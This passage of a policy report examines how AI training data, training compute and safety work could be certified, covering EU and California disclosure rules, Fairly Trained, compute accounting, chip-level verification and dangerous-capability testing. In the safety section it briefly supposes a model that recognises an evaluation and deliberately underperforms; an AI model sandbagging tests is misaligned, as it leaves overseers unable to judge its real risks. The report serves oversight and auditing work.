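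Existing proofs have two further weaknesses. They use exact whole numbers, while GPUs round as they calculate, so a proof describes a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the proof or the method for checking it also reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to keep the model's design private too, which is one reason their system is more complicated.

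### Truthful records of falsely labelled data

Suppose a developer downloads 100 pirated books and saves them in a folder called "licensed". The platform that trains the model would sign a correct hash of the folder, and a training witness would correctly record each passage. A zero-knowledge proof could go further. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) can prove that every text came from an approved list and that the developer kept to a quota for each kind of data. But that proof would also be valid if the developer had put the pirated books on the list.

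Energy certificates have the same gap. A meter doesn't show whether a power station burned wood or coal, and the EU's biofuel database doesn't show whether cooking oil was really waste. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from computing, in which a trusted computer can prove that it took a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

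A sound record still makes the lie riskier, because it establishes what the developer used. If people can search the record, the author of one of the 100 books can find her own text and ask to see the licence. She couldn't do this with a proof that kept the data entirely secret, unless the developer also agreed to prove something about her book.

A better solution is to let someone other than the developer supply the label. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects a technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. To make its case without publishing the records, the bank commits in advance to the set of records it has authorised for use. The company then proves that it trained the model correctly and shows whether each record it used belongs to that set, without revealing any of the records to the auditor.

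Publishers could do the same with the books they have licensed to a developer. (This extension is an inference.) Making a false claim would then require a second party's help, as with an invoice for used cooking oil. The method would work less well for the millions of web pages whose owners keep no such list. A publisher could also wrongly include books it doesn't hold the rights to.

Sharma tested the method only on very simple statistical models, using data on credit card customers. Proving one training step took up to about 3 seconds, and checking whether a record was authorised added 4.5 milliseconds. If longer texts took no more time to check, one processor could check a billion of them in about 52 days, so the check itself might be practical on a large scale. An important gap remains because the company commits to its data separately for the training proof and the authorisation proof,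 and nothing yet forces the two commitments to match. The company could in principle train the model on one set of records and show authorisation for another.

Text written by other AI models makes labelling harder still. Allen and colleagues cite estimates that 80% of training data will be synthetic by 2028. A developer could ask an older model to write a million pages, train a new model on them and truthfully label every page as synthetic. If the older model had learned from pirated books, the new model's certificate would be accurate but omit the piracy, which is what an author would most want to know about. To disclose this, the certificate would have to identify the older model and state whether anyone had certified its training.

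## What do laws and private labels require developers to say about training data?

The EU and California both require developers to write a description of their training data, but neither requires technical proof of how they trained a model. A private label from the nonprofit Fairly Trained goes slightly further, because someone outside the company reads the developer's application before granting the label.

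### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including free and open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from the main training run to fine-tuning.

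Developers give only very rough quantities on the form. For text, they tick one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Maynard (2026), who collects these summaries in a database, notes that such broad ranges don't show how much data one developer used relative to another.

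The detail required about sources depends on where the data came from:

- For free public datasets, the developer must name and link to the "large" ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training.
- For websites it scraped itself, it must name its crawler (the program that collects the pages) and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
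- For data licensed from rightsholders, it only has to say that it has licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
- It must name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them.
- For synthetic data, it must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data.

These thresholds leave a lot out. A developer that uses public datasets containing 10 trillion tokens of text has to name only those with more than 300 billion tokens. At 100,000 tokens per book, a collection of three million books could be described only in general terms, without being named. A large company that scraped a million websites would list 100,000 of them, and the owners of the other 900,000 would have to ask whether theirs were included. The Commission recommends that developers answer such requests but doesn't require it.

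The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets. Developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of their data, and they need to disclose little about their licences because the rightsholders who signed them already know about them.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't reasonably obtain the information. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that amendments in 2026 changed some of the AI Act's other deadlines. The 2027 date for older models still stood in August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

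### What a reader can verify from a summary

Few developers complied at first. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four summaries and a fifth document that resembled one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group where two of the three researchers work, keeps a running list in *GPAI Training Transparency* that has since grown to 80 summaries. The group thinks another 46 models should have one.

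The lab gave OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which is typical of the largest developers. OpenAI ticked the top box for text, images, audio and video. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its many editions it used. When asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and wrote that it has broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

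In the space for domain names, OpenAI listed only categories, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". OpenAI could defend this by citing the Commission's notice, which describes the list as "in a summarised narrative form". But the form asks for names like "example.com" and suggests a downloadable file, which a few categories wouldn't require. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had said which websites it crawled.

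Judging by what OpenAI's summary discloses, a newspaper could search its own server logs for visits by OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and look for its articles in Common Crawl. A match would show that OpenAI could have obtained the articles, but not that it trained GPT-6 Astra on them.

A reader can also look for inconsistencies. OpenAI gives the collection period for its crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. It may have obtained the older data from someone else, but it doesn't explain the 2013 start date.

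The summary is more useful on synthetic data. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models that generated some of it, so a reader can start to trace where the new model's data came from. The list is incomplete because OpenAI also used specialised models that it doesn't name, including some from other companies.

Smaller developers have done better. The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field for its open Apertus models and received an A and an A+. When a developer names and links to its public datasets, an author can download them and search for her book, but she still has to trust that the developer used those datasets and nothing else.

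Blankvoort and colleagues graded what developers wrote about their training data, but did not inspect the data. They gave Bria AI a B+ and an A for Bria 3.2, which the company says it trained only on licensed data. The form doesn't require Bria to name any licensors, so a company can earn a good grade for a claim that outsiders can't check.

They gave their lowest grades, a D and an F, to the document that resembled a summary, which Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

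### What the AI Office checks

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies, including some that had not published a summary, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The office also opened channels for complaints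 and whistleblowers. These could be valuable, since insiders helped expose Germany's false oil-field credits.

These powers are much stronger than those Iceland's energy regulator had over the smelters, but the AI Office uses them to check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly. The European Commission says the office won't assess individual works or check whether a developer used specific content. The office could act against a developer that visibly left out the list of domain names, but it would probably pass one that secretly used a pirate library and filled in the rest of the form properly.

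The EU summary is a producer's own declaration, which is the weakest kind of evidence on the scale used for energy audits, though backed by the threat of a fine.

### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include where the data came from, when the developer collected the data, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reported.

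OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions and few details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). This is probably to be expected, since the law asks for a high-level summary. The disclosures are also self-declarations, which the law doesn't require an auditor to confirm.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general shortly before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the company's constitutional rights, including free speech. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not rule that the law is constitutional, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the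 Regulator* notes.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Supporters of the law filed briefs in July, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy group that backs it, expected the appeals court to rule later in the year.

### Fairly Trained

Ed Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained after leaving Stability AI in November 2023 over the company's use of copyrighted work without permission. Its label certifies that a developer had the right to use all its training data. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires the data to be licensed for training, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide or fully owned by the developer.

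The same conditions apply to any other model the developer builds on and any model that generates its synthetic data. As written, this stops a developer from using pirated books indirectly, through an older model trained on them. The EU summary only has to name these models, and only in some cases.

Applicants to Fairly Trained describe in writing their data, how they check the rights to it and how they keep records for each model they train. Fairly Trained reviews the answers, may ask for more information and repeats the evaluation every year. Applicants pay a submission fee of $150 to $500 and an annual fee of $500 to $6,000, depending on their revenue.

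Nobody inspected the training when the label started. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex said in early 2024 that much of the process was "trust-based" and that his staff did not "dive into your systems". The published procedure still mentions only written submissions. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $6,500 in its first year. That fee might cover a short visit, as in a hydrogen audit, but probably not a search through a large training dataset.

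Newton-Rex considered trust adequate for the time being because companies that train on unlicensed work are usually open about it. That was a reasonable argument for a new label with little money at stake. It would become weaker if large customers began to insist on the label, because a false application would then be worth more. (This is an inference from the biodiesel cases, where relabelling became profitable once the waste label attracted extra credit.)

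The number of label holders is uncertain. Nine companies had the label at the time of the interview, and Fairly Trained announced five more in March 2024, including its first with a language model. According to datalicenses.pages.dev, a catalogue of data licensing projects, at least 16 certifications have been announced, and the real number appears to be larger.

Fairly Trained ranks slightly above the two laws because an outsider reviews each application. A licence could be stronger evidence, like an invoice, if somebody asked the rightsholder to confirm it. But the published procedure doesn't include contacting rightsholders, so the label still depends mainly on the applicant's word.

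### Trade secrets and the rightsholders' reply

Developers object to disclosure because their choice of data is part of what makes their models good. In its lawsuit, xAI called datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A competitor with a full list of sources and the share of each might copy in a week what the developer learned from years of experiments.

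Rightsholders need information about training data to use the rights they already have. The AI Accountability Lab points out that a website owner can't block a crawler if the developer won't name it. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that companies shouldn't decide what the public may know about their systems. CAIDP objects to xAI claiming trade secret protection for material that xAI obtained from other people.

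A recent EU case shows why this information can matter. Like Company, a publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether, among other things, training on news articles infringes publishers' rights. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the court that the questions about training were hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Even a complete EU summary might not have helped, because a small publisher's website could easily fall outside the top 10%.

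The developers' argument is a good reason not to publish the full details of their training data, but a weak reason to withhold them from an inspector. Hydrogen producers show auditors their power contracts, and the full audit reports stay confidential. An author doesn't need the full details either, because she only needs to know whether her own book was used.

### What would turn a declaration into a certificate

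None of the three systems would need to publish much more to support a certificate, but somebody would have to check what developers write. (The proposals here are inferences.)

A certificate would first have to describe one particular model. OpenAI's summary covers GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it was meant to apply to models OpenAI had not yet released. The Commission requires updates when a developer trains a model on significant new data, but a buyer can't tell from the name alone which training a summary describes.

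The developer would then give an auditor a confidential list of every source, with the licence or other legal basis for using it. The auditor would pick entries at random and ask the rightsholders to confirm them. If 2% of the entries were false, checking 200 would give about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. This wouldn't require the auditor to read the whole dataset or the developer to publish it.

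This check can't find a pirate library that the developer left off the list. To find one, the auditor would need to compare the list with records made during training, such as signed hashes of each batch of data. She would also need the power to withdraw the certificate if the list and the records didn't match.

Fairly Trained would be the easiest to adapt, because it already has a clear standard, re-evaluates developers every year and requires them to keep records. It would need enough money for inspections, preferably from a central fund like the one in Gujarat. California already has a duty to publish but would need to add almost everything else. The AI Office can already demand documents and evaluate models, but under the AI Act's recitals it should not check individual works, so the EU might have to give that job to somebody else.

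## Can training compute be metered as electricity is?

A claim about training compute is the closest thing in AI to a claim about a megawatt-hour, because compute is a quantity and comes from chips that an inspector can count. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

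But developers estimate FLOP rather than metering it, and two reasonable estimates of the same training run can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Two estimates of one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For N weights and D tokens, the training compute is therefore roughly:

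C ≈ 6 × N × D

This gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware. The developer used 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and the developer believes that the chips averaged 40% of that speed, a figure known as utilisation:

C = chips × seconds × top speed × utilisation

The result is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 4% above the threshold.

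The utilisation figure is the most likely reason for the gap. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. The run in the example would have used 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 60%. The two estimates agree if the true figure was about 35%.

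Repeated calculations could also explain the gap. Developers often save memory by having chips redo a calculation instead of storing the result. The chips perform these extra operations, but the formula leaves them out. Repeating a little under half of the prediction step would account for the whole gap.

Other mistakes can be much larger. Chips typically run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, so looking up the wrong top speed can double the hardware estimate. Counting the wrong weights can cause an even bigger error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention Kimi K2, which has about 1 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. If a model of that design were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula would give 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer correctly counted only the active weights, and 9 × 10²⁵ if it counted all of them.

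According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but not to settle a case near the threshold.

### What the Commission tells developers to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method. They are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the law. A developer must document its assumptions and give an estimate that, in its own best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. In the example, both estimates could meet this standard, because the hardware figure is within 30% of 9 × 10²⁴. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra obligations would prefer the formula.

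The lower figure might also be correct, since the European Commission (2025) lets developers leave out repeated calculations. In general, compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities. For example, a developer that has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly available. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and research that only taught their staff how to train more efficiently.

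Under the Commission's rule, a developer that combines the weights of several models must count the compute used to train each of them. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting only the largest, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. If a developer combined ten models that each took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the result would be above the threshold under the Commission's rule but far below it under the one Erben and colleagues recommended.

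The most questionable exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent". The parent's training doesn't count towards the small model's total. A developer could spend 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a parent that it never releases, then use 2 × 10²⁴ to distil it into a product. If generating the practice data took little compute, the product would stay well below the threshold. (This example is an inference from the guidelines.)

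Companies that modify someone else's model need compute figures too. As a rule of thumb, they take on a developer's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, they use a fixed limit instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A compute certificate for the original model would give them the actual figure.

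A model's size is not enough to work out how much compute its training took. In the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 1 billion weights took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly nine times as much as another with 3.8 billion weights. Even the Commission had to assume 50% utilisation for the 1-billion-weight model, because its documentation gave only the number of hours that the chips ran.

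### What a meter can measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, concludes that there is no simple way to measure from the outside how fast an AI chip is calculating. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%. An electricity meter on a rack of servers can show when the chips are running, so it measures chip-hours well. To convert energy into operations, an auditor would also need to know how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy, which depends on the type of work, the temperature, the cooling and how worn the chips are. The same reading could correspond to one number of operations for training and another for answering users' questions.

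Sources disagree about how well developers know their own training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that companies may not even track the exact amount. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts because compute is so expensive. Both could be right, since a developer could keep careful accounts of the chip-hours it pays for without counting the operations those chips perform.

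Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already record usage for billing. A cloud company therefore seems the nearest equivalent to the grid operator that reads a wind farm's meter. The company can usually see how many chips a customer used, how they were connected and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or code. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud company to send these records to the regulator.

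A cloud company that reports a developer's computing use isn't independent if it belongs to the developer or is a close partner. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. The EU would find it difficult to force cloud companies to report, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

### How to show that no large run is missing

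Compute accounting is a way to check for training runs that a developer kept secret. An auditor works out the total capacity of a data centre, subtracts the work the developer has declared and verified, and checks whether the remainder is large enough to hide anything important.

For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the developer has certificates for 85 million, covering training, research, serving customers and idle time. That leaves 2.6 million uncertified. If the chips ran at 60% utilisation during those hours, they could have performed 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can therefore support the claim that no undeclared run above 10²⁵ FLOP took place there that year.

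The same percentage is much less reassuring in a larger data centre. One company had already connected 100,000 chips in a single cluster by July 2024. If certificates covered 97% of that cluster's time, the other 3% would leave room for five undeclared runs above the threshold. To rule out even one, the certificates would have to cover about 99.5%. (These calculations are illustrations and don't come from Baker and colleagues.)

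A developer could also hide a run by exaggerating how long its declared work took. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor assume the work was done efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (top speed per hour × highest realistic utilisation)

In the first example, the developer used 7.2 million chip-hours for a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 60% utilisation, 4.2 million would have been enough. The other 3 million might have gone to a secret run, or the developer might have used its chips inefficiently. The higher the efficiency an auditor assumes, the more honest developers she will suspect and the fewer cheats she will miss. To tell a secret run from inefficiency, she could check whether the pattern of power use matches the declared work, or help the developer reach the expected efficiency.

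Compute accounting resembles the calculation of the residual mix (this comparison is an inference), because both look at what is left after certified amounts are subtracted. A large residual mix is normal, but in compute accounting the remainder could include an undeclared run, so it has to be small. Certificates would have to cover nearly all the work in a data centre, including work that no customer has asked anyone to certify. A voluntary system like the one for GOs couldn't achieve that unless the developer agreed to an audit of the whole site.

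The auditor wouldn't need to check all this work in equal detail. To confirm that no training went undeclared, she would mainly have to show that the other chips weren't training anything. That may become harder, because in some newer training methods a model generates many answers and learns from them, and generating those answers looks much like serving customers.

This approach suits compute better than data. Baker and colleagues note that large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, whereas a dataset takes up very little space and may have many other uses. Nobody can list all the data a company possesses and subtract what it has declared. Compute accounting can still help with a claim such as "no pirated books" by limiting how much unrecorded training could have happened, but it can't rule out a small amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)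 reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run. For the model in the example, that is at most about 42,000 chip-hours at 60% utilisation, or 0.05% of the data centre's annual chip-hours.

### Meters on and beside the chips

The secure hardware discussed earlier can sign a record of a job that the developer chooses to disclose, but compute accounting needs a record of every job. Baker and colleagues think chips could keep such a record if they ran only approved system software, which would stop the developer from deleting records or declining to create them.

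In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processors would combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X FLOP", without revealing the exact figure. They could also confirm that nobody had ever trained a model above some limit on a particular set of chips. If someone tried to open a case, the device would erase its signing key.

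This would be close to a real compute meter, but its requirements are demanding. The device's case would have to withstand attacks by governments, its design would have to be open to inspection, and all sides would have to trust the factories. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones may be less secure and support only simple rules. The statements would cover only chips that had the device.

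Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which rival countries sign an agreement on AI and each expects the other to cheat. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their work | Early versions exist | Attackers can probably defeat current versions |
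| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Simpler taps miss much of the traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors | Auditors compare readings with declared work and rerun parts of it | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
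| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Already exists | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The hardware layers would be expensive. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors would avoid that cost, but precise measurement might require millions of them, one for every chip.

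Checks that rely on people cost less and are more useful than they may seem. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. A company that wanted to hide a large training run would have to keep many people quiet, including some at its suppliers. This protection will weaken as AI does more of the research.

### Hidden chips and trade secrets

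Metering a developer's data centres is wasted effort if the developer has another one that the auditor doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will look for the easiest way around it. They suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, which would be difficult for chips already in use. Satellite images can help find large data centres, but a developer could disguise one or spread a training run over many small sites.

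Developers also worry that a full check would expose their trade secrets. One solution is a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspector supplies the machines and makes sure they run the right tests, while the developer controls what leaves the room, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". A basic check of compute requires less disclosure. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation partly because the number of chips and their running time reveal less than a model's design or the size of its dataset.

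Some verification proposals would let chips block work that breaks the rules. This could be dangerous, because whoever controlled the rules could shut down a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Most of this technology isn't ready. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers made substantial progress. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that enforcement of compute rules still relied on developers' own reports. They have proposed a cryptographic system and see compute limits as its first use. With this system, a developer could prove during training that its compute was staying below a threshold.

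For now, Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates. If the two differed by more than a factor of ten, the regulator would treat that as evidence of a violation. It could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. These checks are cheap, but they would catch only clumsy cheating. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report half as many tokens and half the utilisation, and its two estimates would agree perfectly. (This is an inference.)

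### Why compute is a weaker guide to capability

Regulators can now infer less about what a model can do from its training compute, even when the figure is accurate. Compute was a good guide to capability when developers got most of their improvements from larger training runs. Better methods have since reduced the compute needed to reach a given level, and trained models can also perform better by working longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", partly because this extra work can sometimes use as much compute as a small training run.

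Distillation further weakens the link between compute and ability, because a small model can acquire abilities from one trained with much more compute. The growing importance of training after the main run also weakens it, because such training can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute for this later training, to improve the model's reasoning.

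These changes make it hard to decide where to set a threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can now do what once took much more compute. But larger budgets put more and more models above the threshold, including some that are no longer close to the most advanced. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the most capable models.

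The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing the figure. The 10²⁵ threshold was still in force in June.

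Compute is still useful as a first filter, because a regulator can ask for an estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so a low figure doesn't guarantee lighter treatment.

A certificate would stay useful longer if it recorded measurements, not just whether a model was above or below 10²⁵ FLOP. (This is an inference.) Australia's hydrogen certificates state emissions and leave governments to set their own limits. A compute certificate could give the chip type, the metered chip-hours and the estimated FLOP with its margin of error. It could list the main training run, later training and synthetic data generation separately, and identify any parent model. If the EU changed its threshold or its rules on what to count, a regulator could recalculate the total from the same certificate.

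## Can the safety work done on a model be certified?

Safety work has no unit of measurement equivalent to the chip-hour. A developer can count the tests it ran or the hours its staff spent on them, but neither total measures how much safer the model became. A certificate could state that the developer followed a procedure, that it followed the procedure well, or that the model is safe as a result. Buyers mostly want to know whether the model is safe, but it is much easier to check whether the developer followed a procedure.

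### A dangerous-capability test

An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. A developer wants to know whether its new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, so it tests the model on 200 questions about difficult laboratory work. Under the developer's policy, a model that scores above 60% needs stronger safeguards before release. The new model scores 45%, and the developer releases it without those safeguards.

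An auditor could fairly easily confirm that the test took place from a signed record containing hashes of the weights, the questions and the answers. She could also regrade a sample of the answers to check the score.

It is harder to tell whether the test was good, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. Suppose they allowed one attempt at each question and no tools. Someone who wanted a weapon would let the model search scientific papers and try several times, and it might then score 70%. The model might also have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. The signed record would be genuine in all these cases, so the auditor needs to know enough about biology and AI to see what the testers should have done differently.

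Even a good test wouldn't show that the model is safe. The model might be more dangerous in a field nobody tested, such as cyberattacks, or thieves might steal its weights and remove the safeguards.

There is also a statistical limit. Suppose the developer sends the model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is:

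(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that wrongly answers 0.3% of the requests it should refuse still has about a 5% chance of refusing all 1,000 in a test. If a model passes this test, its developer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but not that it is zero. If users sent a million such requests a year, the model could still answer up to 3,000 of them. This limit holds only if the real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers look for wording that nobody has tested.

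In one case in 2026, the three claims did not all hold. Anthropic's February risk report argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report and found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

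METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence Anthropic presented. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. Anthropic completed the assessment but did parts of it badly, and its conclusion was probably still right.

### What the rules require

Current rules mostly govern procedure. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Before releasing a model, they must send the AI Office a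 report on its risks and safeguards.

Signatories must normally also bring in independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office can question the results and run its own evaluations.

The Code has each developer define its own measurable levels of risk and decide which ones it would accept. The equivalent in hydrogen certification would be letting each producer set its own emissions limit.

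California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause.

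New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The state amended it to closely resemble California's law, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. Neither state requires an independent expert to confirm that a developer's risk assessment is sound, so officials will depend heavily on incident reports and whistleblowers to learn of problems.

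Companies can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks whether the company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly inspections. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The certificate doesn't contradict METR's criticism of the February report, because the standard requires a company to have a process for assessing risks but sets no threshold that a model must meet.

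Of these four, the EU Code comes closest to checking whether a developer did its safety work well, but none of them certifies that a particular model is safe.

### Graded assurance and licensed auditors

One proposal is to tell buyers how thoroughly somebody checked the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company's risks as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

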